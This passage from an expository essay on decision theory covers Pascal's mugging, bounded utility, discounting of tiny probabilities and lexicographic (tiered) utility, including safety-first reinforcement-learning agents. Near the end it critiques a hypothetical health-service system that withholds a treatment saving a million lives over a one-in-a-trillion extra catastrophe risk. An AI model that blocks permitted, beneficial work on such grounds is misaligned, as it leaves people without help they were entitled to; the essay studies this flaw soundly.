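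That preference leads to a cycle. Suppose an agent always prefers one extra year of happy life for sure to avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing any number of years. Someone will draw one of a thousand numbered tickets, and the agent considers this sequence of prospects:

| Prospect | Years of happy life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 on every ticket |
| 1 | 1 on ticket 1, and 1,002 on the rest |
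| 2 | 2 on tickets 1 and 2, and 1,003 on the rest |
| … | … |
| 999 | 999 on tickets 1 to 999, and 2,000 on ticket 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 on every ticket |

Each step adds a year to every ticket and then takes 1,001 years from one ticket. The agent prefers each prospect to the one before, so it moves from prospect 0 to prospect 1,000. But prospect 0 gives one more year on every ticket than prospect 1,000, so the agent must also prefer prospect 0. If the agent requires a larger benefit or a smaller probability, the same argument works with larger benefits or more tickets.

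The argument assumes only that preferences aren't cyclic, that the agent prefers the better of two certain outcomes, and that any outcome could be improved. These assumptions are much weaker than separability. Tarsney concludes that nobody should accept the general requirement, though he doesn't entirely rule out very long cycles of preference.

If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it must refuse the extra year at some step. Tarsney suggests giving up completeness instead. An agent could start with no preference between neighbouring prospects and then treat each choice as settling its preference from then on. It could accept the extra year 999 times and then refuse the last trade, because its earlier choices commit it to preferring prospect 999 to prospect 0, which it already prefers to prospect 1,000.

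This protects the agent from a certain loss, but not from an almost certain one. Prospect 999 has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving the agent 999 years, two fewer than it had at the start. Tarsney accepts that taking so many of the trades might be unreasonable, but doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma also applies to his view. Their definition of timidity requires only that a slightly more probable payoff is not worse than any larger but slightly less probable one, which is also true when the agent can't rank the two. So an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences is still timid if it isn't reckless. It can refuse the mugger without judging that keeping the wallet is better.

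## Keeping real numbers: bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

Pascal can refuse the mugger without giving up real-valued utility. He can put a limit on utility, so that no promise is large enough to make up for a tiny probability, or he can leave it unlimited and ignore probabilities below some threshold. Either option makes him timid in the sense of Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma. These are the conservative options, so a proposal to replace real-valued utility has to improve on them.

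### A cap on utility

Suppose Pascal's utility for having x happy days ahead of him is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k),

where e is about 2.718 and k is a fixed number of days. Having k days ahead has utility 0.63, having 5k days has 0.993, and no finite number of days reaches 1.

Say that he expects w happy days, that paying the mugger costs him c of them, and that the mugger keeps his promise with probability p. If the mugger keeps it, Pascal's utility is still below 1, however much he was promised. If not, he is left with w − c days. Paying can be worthwhile only if

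p + (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−(w − c)/k)) > 1 − e^(−w/k),

which simplifies to c < −k × ln(1 − p). For small p, the right-hand side is almost exactly k × p. With k at 10,000 days and p at one in 10 quadrillion, the most Pascal would pay is a trillionth of a day, or less than a ten-millionth of a second. The wallet is worth a whole day to him, so he keeps it. He still takes more ordinary long shots, since at odds of one in 1,000 he would pay up to ten days.

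The protection depends on how large k is. If k were 10^20 days, utility would still be bounded, but Pascal would give up as many as 10,000 days at the mugger's original odds.

A cap also works for infinite prizes. Eternal life can have a utility of exactly 1, which puts it above every finite life without violating continuity. A St Petersburg game with happy days as prizes has a finite expected utility. But a cap doesn't help an agent that values total welfare in an infinite world, because if the total is ∞ whatever the agent does, all its options have utility 1.

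The formula has no lower limit. At x = −10k, utility is about −22,000, so a mugger who threatens enough suffering can still get the wallet. A function such as u(x) = x/(k + |x|), which stays between −1 and 1, prevents threats from working too, but it makes the agent oddly willing to take risks when outcomes are bad. The certainty of k days of suffering has utility −1/2. A coin toss between no suffering and a billion times k days of it has utility slightly above −1/2, so the agent prefers the toss. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially hard to believe, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad.

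Both functions rise whenever x rises, so they rank outcomes in the same order as x. The same method can fit any real-valued ranking of outcomes between two limits, and it changes only the agent's attitude to risk. An agent can therefore hold that every extra happy life is as valuable as the one before and still have bounded utility.

However, Kosonen (2022) argues in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that combining bounded utility with additive value leads agents to choose prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. For instance, suppose an agent can either give a million people 1 unit of welfare each or toss one coin that gives them all 3 units or nothing. If k is 10,000 units in the second formula, the agent prefers the sure option (utility 0.99) to the toss (about 0.5), although the toss gives each person higher expected welfare.

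### Savage's axioms and Kennaway's objection

One argument for capping utility is that rationality requires it. In 1954 Leonard Savage published axioms about acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. The axioms yield both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. His seventh axiom, P7, covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under P7, if an act f is at least as good as each outcome that another act g might produce, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds with "at most as good" in place of "at least as good", and when the agent compares the acts supposing that some event happens.

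Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded. Savage did not realise this, but Peter Fishburn proved it, and Savage included the result in his second edition. If utility had no upper limit, there would be an act f, with prizes like those of a St Petersburg game, that was better than any single outcome. Let g be the same as f except for a slightly better prize when the first toss lands heads. By Savage's sure-thing principle, g is better than f. But f is better than each outcome of g, so by Savage's axiom P7 f is at least as good as g, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that utility must have a lower limit.

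Without P7, utility can be unbounded, but the other axioms guarantee that expected utility matches the agent's preferences only for acts with finitely many outcomes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have the same limitation.

Richard Kennaway objects that the cap comes from how Savage's axioms treat infinite gambles, so it is no reason to think that value is limited. A game that pays n units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n has no largest prize, but its expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. If the game is stopped after a fixed number of tosses, its expected utility approaches 2 as that number grows. Savage's axioms exclude this well-behaved game along with the ones that cause problems.

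Kennaway's revised axioms start with acts that have finitely many outcomes and add other acts as limits of these. Any agent that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies the revised ones, and so do some agents with unbounded utility. Kennaway compares this to integration. Some functions have no integral over the whole number line, and mathematicians accept this instead of bounding the real numbers.

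This is a good answer to the claim that the axioms of rational choice require a cap, but it doesn't remove the difficulties of unbounded utility. The St Petersburg game still ties with the better Petrograd game, so the sure-thing principle fails for such games. The Pasadena game's utility is undefined, which leaves an agent without guidance if it thinks someone might offer it the game. Since the mugger's offer has only finitely many outcomes, an agent with unbounded utility still pays him.

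### What the cap costs

A cap affects likely prizes as well as unlikely ones. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a fair coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If we use the exponential formula with k at 10,000 days and count misery as negative happy time, the utility of 10^10 years is within 10^−158,000,000 of the maximum, so B can gain no more than that on heads. The extra second of misery on tails lowers utility by about 10^−9. The agent therefore prefers A, and gives up an even chance of a life 10^70 times as long to avoid one second of misery.

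Raising k only changes the numbers at which the problem appears. With k at 10^13 years, the agent prefers B, and it still refuses to give its wallet to a mugger who has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of keeping his word. But it would go back to preferring A if A offered 10^15 years, and it would now give up nearly ten years of its life to a mugger with a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping his word.

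A cap on utility can even favour a policy that is unlikely to work. In Beckstead and Thomas's "lingering doubt" case, life in Utopia is extremely good, and historians have good evidence that it was in the past too, but they can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

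If the records are true, the world is so close to the cap that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. If they are false, the world is only moderately good, and helping a few people makes a relatively large difference. The second policy can therefore have the higher expected utility, though it will almost certainly help nobody.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) gives a starker example. An agent is almost certain that the world contains 10^10 happy lives, but there is a 10^−18 probability that it contains only the agent. One option adds 10^60 lives if the world is big, and the other adds one life if the world is small. If k in the exponential formula is 10^8 lives, the first option adds less than 10^−43 to expected utility and the second adds about 10^−26. The agent therefore gives up a near-certain gain of 10^60 lives for a 10^−18 chance of adding one life, which Barrett considers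 worse than recklessness.

A defender of caps can answer part of this. Russell's suggestion of a separate cap for each region of the world could be extended to periods of history, so that past horrors wouldn't affect the value of helping people now. This doesn't help with the coin toss, because the happy years there all belong to one life. The defender might say that nobody has reliable intuitions about 10^80 years. But Beckstead and Thomas allow that recklessness could be defended in a similar way, so this reply doesn't favour caps in particular.

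They also describe a difficulty for every timid theory, whether or not it uses a cap. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of starting, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000 lives, but one time in a hundred it will then malfunction after starting and save only 999. A second modification would raise the usual number to 100,000 and lower the number in a malfunction to 998. Each change multiplies the usual number by ten and saves one fewer life in a malfunction. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 9.9 per cent, and none otherwise. Every timid theory implies, in some case like this one, that the final machine is no better than the original.

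### Ignoring small probabilities

The second remedy, treating very small probabilities as zero, is almost as old as the St Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because he took that to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore.

Among recent defenders, Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits ignoring tiny probabilities but does not require it. Kosonen notes that Smith's rule might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, in which case it would not protect Pascal from the mugger. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that rationality does require ignoring tiny probabilities, and put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. With that threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth about 50 units, because the agent ignores every result after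 the fiftieth toss.

Under the plain threshold rule, the agent drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the expected utility. The result depends on how finely the agent divides outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and a traveller has an even chance of winning a holiday at a hotel, which will assign the winner one of 10,000 rooms at random. If the holiday counts as one outcome, its probability is far above the threshold. If the holiday in each room counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the traveller ignores them all. The only outcome left is no holiday, so the traveller places no value on the chance of winning.

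The traveller could group together the outcomes they like equally, but this fails if they care slightly about the view from each room. In Kosonen's example, a dart might land on any point of a board, and each point has a different utility and a probability of zero.

The rule also violates statewise dominance, since it treats a negligible chance of a million dollars as no better than nothing. Letting the ignored outcomes break ties fixes that case, but not the following one, also from Kosonen, in which the threshold is 3 per cent and utility equals money:

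| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is better in the second column and the same everywhere else. But the agent ignores the $100 prize in both prospects, because its total probability is 1 per cent in A and 2 per cent in B. After rescaling, A has a 50/99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and B has a 49/98 chance, worth $5.00, so the agent prefers A.

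Ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes can make an agent's preferences cyclic. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Prospect A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise. An agent that compares two prospects at a time, and ignores states with a probability below 2 per cent, prefers A to B because of the 2 per cent chance of $1,000. It prefers B to C because it ignores the number 1. When it compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, because C pays differently on each, so the agent ignores both and prefers C.

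### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting ignores extreme outcomes instead. Beckstead and Thomas formulate it as the most defensible rule of this kind they can find. The agent orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, then removes outcomes from the bottom until their total probability reaches the threshold, and does the same from the top. If an outcome straddles a cut, the agent removes only part of its probability. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and calculates the expected value, using the removed extremes only to break ties.

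In the example with the 3 per cent threshold, the cut at the top removes the 1 per cent chance of $100 and 2 points of the chance of $10 from A, and the 2 per cent chance of $100 and 1 point of the chance of $10 from B. Each prospect then has a 48/94 chance of $10, worth $5.11. The tie goes to B, whose expected value without cuts is $6.90, compared with $6.00 for A. The hotel rooms don't matter either, because the agent looks at the total probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome.

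With the tie-breaker, the rule only partly keeps real numbers. Each outcome still has a real-valued utility, but the agent compares prospects by two numbers, using the second only when the first is tied.

The main problem is an abrupt change at the threshold. Suppose a chance of creating 10^80 lives falls just below the threshold, and a chance of creating one life is two trillionths of a per cent higher, which puts it above. The agent then considers the first chance no better than the second. Just above the threshold, the agent takes long shots as readily as a reckless agent does. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value is unbounded, the agent would give up any sure benefit for a 0.000011 probability of some large enough finite prize. No threshold rules out all the objectionable long shots without also ruling out some reasonable gambles.

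### A money pump against discounting

Kosonen considers tail discounting and a close relative, stochastic discounting, the most plausible versions. If a gain or loss is too improbable to count, an agent using stochastic discounting gives it the same value as the largest gain or loss that is probable enough to count. Both rules avoid the dominance violations and the cycle above, but they violate independence.

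Suppose an agent that uses stochastic discounting ignores probabilities below 2 per cent. It prefers getting nothing to a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. If we mix each option with a 98 per cent chance of $1, the first becomes a 98 per cent chance of $1 and a 2 per cent chance of nothing, and the second becomes a 99 per cent chance of $1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000. The agent ignores the loss, so it prefers the second mixture, however large the loss. Tail discounting with a threshold of 1 per cent gives the same result.

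An exploiter can use this. The agent starts with the second mixture, and the exploiter will let it swap the coin toss for nothing if the 2 per cent event happens. The agent knows it would accept, so it is in effect holding the first mixture, which it likes less. It therefore pays a small fee to remove the option to swap and keep the second mixture. It could have kept that mixture for free by refusing every offer.

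The agent could avoid exploitation by planning to refuse the swap and sticking to that plan. Kosonen finds this untenable, because the agent would then have to choose a coin toss that might lose it a million dollars over losing nothing. Even without an exploiter, the agent would be willing to commit to the coin toss before learning whether the 2 per cent event had happened. Kosonen concludes that every version of discounting has significant problems.

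### Barrett's defence

Barrett thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting. In his main example, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. Although the research has an expected value of a billion lives, he takes it as given that the donor should save the thousand.

He answers the worry about an abrupt threshold by saying that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a few grains are not a heap. Similarly, a small drop in probability never seems to make it negligible, yet some probabilities clearly are. This explains why every step towards a long shot looks like an improvement even though the long shot itself looks like a bad choice. The vagueness is less helpful to an agent whose probabilities fall in the vague zone, since the agent still has to choose.

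Tail discounting can still favour long shots, so Barrett also amends it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. An outcome that good is then too probable to fall in the tail, so the extra 10^−18 probability from funding the research counts in full, and the donor should fund it. Similarly, Pascal would pay the mugger if he already had a fair chance of reaching heaven. Barrett is inclined towards difference-making discounting, in which the agent works out what each option changes, compared with what would happen anyway, and cuts off the tails of those changes. The donor should then save the thousand instead.

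This rule sometimes violates stochastic dominance, as Barrett admits, and it has its own money pump. Suppose an agent ignores chances of up to 5 per cent and starts with a sure $1,000,000. It will pay a little to swap this for a 95 per cent chance of the million plus a sure $50, because it ignores the 5 per cent chance of losing the million. It will then pay to swap that for a 90 per cent chance of the million plus a sure $100. Swapping back to the sure million would now raise its chance of the million by 10 percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so the agent pays a third time to return to where it started.

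Barrett replies that reckless agents are open to worse exploitation, since a version of Lin's trade in St Petersburg tickets can cost them any finite sum. He concludes that money pumps give no reason to prefer recklessness to discounting. But the pump against recklessness needs a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, while an exploiter can pump a discounter with a few ordinary sums of money.

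Barrett acknowledges that an agent with bounded utility can avoid both pumps, but he sets that option aside because of how such an agent chooses when an enormous benefit is likely. For example, a donor whose utility is near the bound would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a 90 per cent chance of producing 10^27 lives.

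## Ranking values in tiers: lexicographic utility

Bounded utility and discounting both represent the value of each outcome with one real number. An agent can instead give each outcome a list of numbers, with the most important value first, and compare later entries only when the earlier ones are equal. It can then rank salvation above any amount of money, or safety above any amount of output, without using infinite values.

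### An order that doesn't fit on the number line

A lexicographic order ranks lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words. To compare two lists, we find the first position where they differ, and the list with the larger number there ranks higher. So (3, 0) ranks above (2, 1,000,000), and (3, 1) ranks above (3, 0).

No function can assign a real number to every pair of real numbers and keep this order. Suppose f did. For every real number x, (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so f(x, 1) is greater than f(x, 0), and there is an interval between them. If y is greater than x, then (y, 0) ranks above (x, 1), so the interval for y lies entirely above the interval for x, and the two don't overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each real number would have a different fraction. But there are too few fractions for that, because all the fractions can be listed in a numbered sequence and the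 real numbers cannot.

A single number is enough if the first entry must be a whole number. An agent that cares first about how many people it saves, n, and then about how many dollars it has left, m, could rank outcomes by n + m/(m + 1). The second term never reaches 1, so no amount of money makes up for a life. But these numbers only give the order of outcomes. If the agent used them to calculate expected values, a sure dollar would be worth 1/2, the same as an even chance of saving one person. An agent that puts lives first must rank prospects by the expected number of people saved, which need not be a whole number, so the proof applies again.

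### Hausner's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern already recognised that utilities might violate continuity, as Herzberg notes in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009). In 1954, Hausner generalised their theorem by dropping continuity. If an agent's preferences between prospects satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, each outcome can be assigned a list of numbers so that the agent prefers whichever prospect has the lexicographically higher expected list. The expected list is averaged entry by entry, so an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 10) has the expected list (0.5, 5). Ordinary expected utility is the case where the list has one entry.

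The tiers come from comparing improvements. For Gustafsson's candy lover, even a tiny chance of living instead of dying outweighs a near certainty of two bars instead of one. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, call the second improvement infinitesimal relative to the first. Two improvements belong to the same tier if neither is infinitesimal relative to the other. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) shows that this grouping accounts for the whole hierarchy.

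The numbers are less definite than ordinary utilities. We can shift and rescale each entry separately, and we can also add any multiple of a higher-tier entry to a lower-tier one. The addition doesn't affect the ranking, because the lower entry matters only when the higher entries are equal, and then it changes by the same amount for both prospects. So if one prospect has entries (1, 5) and another has (0, 4), the fact that 5 is larger than 4 has no meaning.

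Lists solve two of the problems that ∞ caused in Pascal's wager. If salvation is (1, 0) and each ordinary outcome is (0, u) for some number u, then wagering outright is better than tossing a coin to decide, because its first entry is twice as large. This is Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule, which is no longer ad hoc because it follows from three of the standard axioms and a preference for any chance of salvation over any earthly good. Rival gods who damn each other's followers also no longer produce ∞ − ∞. If damnation is (−1, 0), the Catholic life in the earlier example has a first entry of 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, and the Muslim life has −0.08.

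### How many tiers?

The list is finite when there are finitely many outcomes, though some recent statements of Hausner's theorem, including the one by Shakerinava and colleagues, present the list as finite in every case. A prospect over m outcomes is fixed by m − 1 probabilities, since all m must sum to 1, and an agent never needs more than m − 1 entries. With three outcomes, for example, two tiers are enough.

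With infinitely many outcomes, the list can be endless. Suppose an agent ranks prospects by the probability of living at least one more day, breaks ties by the probability of living at least two more days, then three, and so on. These preferences satisfy all three axioms, but each day is infinitely less important than the one before, so no finite list can represent the preferences. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the tiers can come in any order, including one with no highest tier.

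Herzberg gets a finite list by adding an axiom. He assumes that the agent satisfies continuity among ordinary outcomes and that there are also n special prizes, ranked in order. Any chance of a special prize, however small, is better than every prospect that involves only lower-ranked prizes and ordinary outcomes. The list then needs exactly n + 1 entries. Herzberg suggests that military choices can have this structure, such as those of a commander who would risk nearly everything to win the war and would risk all supplies to conserve manpower.

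An agent can rank values in tiers without being able to compare every pair of options. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, describe someone who wants fame, love and money. This person gives x units of fame and y units of love two scores, (2x + y)/3 and (x + 2y)/3. When two bundles have different scores, the person prefers one to the other only if it does at least as well on both scores. Money matters only when both scores are equal. One unit of fame and one unit of love are then incomparable, but two units of fame are better than one of love. For any agent whose preferences satisfy independence and transitivity, there is a family of lexicographic rankings such that the agent ranks one prospect at least as high as another exactly when every ranking in the family does.

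Their 2017 paper also gives people who already doubt completeness a reason to doubt continuity. On one version of continuity, if x is better than y, then x mixed with a small enough chance of anything else is still better than y. On another, if y mixed with a chance of x is better than z however small that chance is, then y is at least as good as z. Both seem to capture the idea that a vanishingly small probability can't make a large difference. But for preferences that satisfy independence and transitivity, the two versions together imply completeness. Someone who thinks that fame and love are sometimes incomparable must therefore reject at least one version, and then has less reason to trust the intuition behind the other.

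### Putting safety first

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, programs learn from a numerical reward. The reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of this reward, a single number received at each step. An agent that puts safety above everything else is a counterexample, and Shakerinava and colleagues work out what such an agent should maximise instead.

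The Safety First axiom makes one unsafe outcome infinitely bad, so any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every safe one. Completeness, transitivity and independence still hold for all prospects, and continuity holds among the safe ones. Two entries are then enough to represent each outcome's value. The unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0), and each safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility.

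In an expected list, the first entry is minus the probability of disaster. The second is the probability of safety multiplied by the expected utility given safety. Suppose a warehouse robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Chance of injuring someone | Parcels delivered if nobody is hurt | Expected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.1% | 50 | (−0.001, 49.95) |
| East | 0.1% | 80 | (−0.001, 79.92) |
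| South | 0.2% | 1,000 | (−0.002, 998) |

The robot takes the east route. It prefers even the north route to the south one, and would still do so if the south route delivered a billion parcels.

A robot makes many decisions in a row, so Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequences of events. They assume that past events don't affect the agent's preferences about what comes next, except that after some events nothing further matters. If e is an event after which the agent can continue, and τ is the rest of the sequence, then

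u(e, then τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ)),

where r(e) is the reward for the event and γ(e) is a positive multiplier, such as a discount factor. Since u₁(τ) is minus the probability of disaster later on, 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for a delivery and then faces a 2 per cent chance of injuring someone, with a further reward of 50 if no one is injured. With a multiplier of 1, the rest of the sequence is worth (−0.02, 49), and the whole is worth (−0.02, 0.98 × 10 + 49) = (−0.02, 58.8). The delivery contributes 9.8 rather than 10 because a later disaster cancels earlier rewards as well. The robot must therefore track both its future risk and its future reward.

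They again claim that a finite list is enough in their more general theorem for sequences, which doesn't use Safety First. The agent that ranks prospects by the chance of one more day, then of two, is a counterexample to this theorem too, since a day already lived doesn't change how it ranks the days ahead. The counterexample doesn't affect the two-entry design, because Safety First and continuity among safe prospects determine the number of tiers.

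### Limits, penalties and lists

Engineers more often handle safety by maximising expected reward among the policies whose risk does not exceed a limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A fast route has an expected reward of 10 and a 2 per cent risk, and a slow route has a reward of 4 and no risk. The best policy is to choose between them with a fair coin, which gives an expected reward of 7 and a risk of exactly 1 per cent. An agent that follows this rule violates independence, because it ranks the slow route above the fast one, which is over the limit, but ranks an equal mixture of the two above the slow route alone.

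The best constrained policy can also depend on where the robot is likely to start. If the robot has an even chance of starting in a building with no risky routes, it can take the fast route whenever it starts in the other building, because its overall risk is still 1 per cent.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that when a lexicographic agent faces a problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is best from every starting state. So the agent doesn't need to randomise or to know where it will start. Ordinary expected-value agents have the same guarantee, which therefore doesn't depend on continuity.

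The proof assumes that the multiplier on every tier is below 1, but in the Safety First design the multiplier on the safety tier is 1, because a disaster next year counts as much as one today. The conclusion still holds if the rewards are discounted. In each state, we keep only the actions that allow the lowest possible probability of eventual disaster. Any policy that uses only these actions achieves that probability. Choosing the policy with the highest discounted reward among them is then an ordinary problem with one tier, which always has a solution of the required kind.

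Another common method is to subtract a fixed penalty for disaster from the reward, so that utility remains a single real number. If the problem is known in advance, this can produce exactly the same behaviour as the lexicographic design. Suppose there are finitely many policies, their expected rewards differ by at most 100, and their probabilities of disaster, where unequal, differ by at least one in a million. Any penalty above 100 million is then large enough. The same penalty may be too small in another environment, where the differences in risk are smaller or the rewards are larger. The lexicographic design works in every environment, but only because it gives up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk.

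### One in a trillion

Suppose a system that runs a country's health service can introduce a treatment that would save a million lives a year. It estimates the risk of catastrophe at 2 in a trillion if it introduces the treatment and 1 in a trillion if it does nothing. The first entries are −0.000000000002 and −0.000000000001, so it does nothing, without considering the million lives in the second tier.

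The obsession with tiny probabilities therefore returns in a worse form. An unbounded expected-value agent needs a larger payoff for each smaller probability, so a mugger has to keep raising the offer. A lexicographic agent gives up every second-tier good for any first-tier improvement, however improbable. Shakerinava and colleagues also mention an agent that wants first to achieve a goal and then to take as little time as possible. This agent would wait a million years to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.90001 per cent.

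The second tier matters only when the first entries are exactly equal. This can happen in a simplified model where several routes have no risk at all, but an agent that estimates risks from evidence will almost never find two that are exactly equal. It therefore behaves almost as if it had only the first tier, which is an ordinary real-valued utility function. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* suggests reading the standard theory this way, so that being indifferent between two options means only not caring enough about the difference to sacrifice any chance of the things that matter most.

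Ordinary goods could still matter to such an agent as means to its first-tier values. For example, a health service that let everyone die might be less able to prevent a catastrophe. But the agent would save lives only for the sake of its first tier, and would stop whenever stopping served that tier better.

Moral philosophers have studied the same difficulty for absolute prohibitions. An absolutist holds that no amount of good can justify breaking a moral duty such as the duty not to kill, but almost every act carries some risk of killing someone. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) uses the example of Gary, who has an absolute duty not to kill and can get to work only by car. If killing has a value of −∞, a safe car is no better than a dangerous one. Lists avoid this, and they can also reflect how many people would die. But Gary must then always take the smallest available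 risk, so he stays at home, like the person Shelly Kagan described as having to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

### Slack and filters

An obvious repair is to let the agent ignore small differences in the first tier. Wray and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2015, in which each objective has an acceptable amount of slack. Suppose the slack is a risk of one in a million, and the agent has three options:

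| Option | Risk of disaster | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 in a million | 2 |
| C | 1.2 in a million | 3 |

If the agent compares options in pairs, it prefers B to A and C to B, because those differences in risk are within the slack. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between them exceeds it. Its preferences are cyclic, so someone can money-pump it. Barrington points out the same problem for a rule that ignores small differences in the probability of a great life.

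The agent can avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the safest available option. It then picks B when all three options are available. If A is removed, B becomes the safest option and C is within the slack, so the agent switches to C. A's availability therefore affects the agent's choice between B and C, even though the agent would never have chosen A. Slack also adds up, so an agent that accepts an extra one-in-a-million risk in each of a thousand decisions accepts a total extra risk of about one in a thousand.

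Under Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, the agent gives each outcome a "duty value" that reflects how far it upholds the agent's duties. The agent rules out every act whose expected duty value falls below a fixed standard, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. This lets Gary drive a safe car but not a dangerous one. In another of Barrington's cases, the battery of an equally safe car powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, so a crash would kill billions. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 8,000 deaths, so the filter can rule this car out while allowing the ordinary one.

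The filter works like the limit in constrained optimisation, so it has the same problem with independence. A coin toss between an act that fails the filter and one that passes can itself pass. Like tail discounting, the filter also has an abrupt threshold.

### Combining tiers with discounting

Gary could also keep his tiers and ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold. He would then drive the safe car if its chance of killing someone was below the threshold. But he would be indifferent between that car and an otherwise identical one that was a thousand times safer, because he would ignore both risks.

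Barrington's main objection to this combination uses an example about the quality of a life. Some philosophers hold that great lives belong to a higher tier than merely good ones. Kosonen has suggested that they could add discounting, so that they need not chase every tiny chance of a great life. Suppose that lives with a welfare level of 80 or more are great, that 0 is as good as not existing, and that the agent ignores states with a probability below one in a million. It chooses between prospects A and Z:

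| State | Probability | Welfare under A | Welfare under Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | about 0.1% | −100 | just under 80 |
| Second state | one in a million | 80 | just under 80 |
| Each of a million other states | just under one in a million | about −100 | about 100 |

The million other states have a total probability of 99.9 per cent, but the agent ignores each of them, and it can't treat them as one state because their welfare levels all differ slightly. In the states that remain, only A offers any chance of a great life, so the agent chooses A, an almost certain hell, over an almost certain heaven. Barrington calls this the Preposterous Conclusion, and shows that it also holds when the agent chooses for any number of people.

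The crude form of discounting is partly to blame. As Barrington acknowledges, a rule based on the total probability of a great life would count Z's 99.9 per cent chance. Tail discounting is a rule of this kind. But the problem also arises in a simpler case that doesn't depend on how the agent divides up states. Suppose A gives a one-in-a-million chance of a life at 80 and otherwise a life at −100, while Z guarantees a life just below 80. An agent with these tiers chooses A, whether it discounts nothing or only probabilities below one in a million. Discounting stops chances below the threshold from affecting the choice, but the tiers work as before for chances just above it.

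Putting terrible lives in the first tier as well doesn't help much. If the tier includes every life at −80 or below, the same example works with a life just above −80 instead of the one at −100. If it includes every life worse than not existing, the agent turns down a near certainty of a very good life to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a life slightly worse than not existing.

### Which tiers the strongest form of independence allows

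Ranking values in tiers does much better on consistency. Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that lexicographically ordered lists of bounded numbers represent exactly the complete and transitive preferences that satisfy countable independence. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single number is enough.

The lists can be infinitely long, and an entry can come after infinitely many others. But every list has a first entry, and any two different lists have a first position where they differ.

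The proof starts at the top tier and works downwards. Countable independence rules out an endless sequence of improvements, each at least twice as large as the one before, so there is a largest scale of value, on which every prospect has a bounded real value. If two prospects have the same value on that scale, any difference between them is infinitely small by comparison. These smaller differences again have a largest scale, which gives the second entry, and the process continues until no differences are left.

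The tiers can therefore continue downwards without end, but not upwards. The agent that ranks prospects by the chance of one more day, then by the chance of two, and so on, has an endless series of lower tiers.

Value within each tier must also be bounded. If a robot puts safety first but its reward for safe outcomes has no upper limit, someone can offer it a St Petersburg game in which every prize is equally safe. The first entries are then all equal, so the robot chooses by its second tier and has the same problem as Lin with her tickets. Discounting future rewards prevents this if the reward at each step is bounded, because the total is then bounded too.

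Russell concludes that infinite value, as in Pascal's wager, raises different difficulties from unbounded finite value, as in the St Petersburg game. Countable independence protects an agent only from the latter. An agent with bounded tiers is timid about the goods within each tier and obsessed with tiny chances of anything in a higher one. If Pascal puts salvation in the first tier and happy days, with a suitable cap on their value, in the second, he keeps his wallet when a mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, but hands it over if he thinks this would raise his chance of salvation by one in 10 quadrillion.

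## Infinite and infinitesimal numbers as utilities

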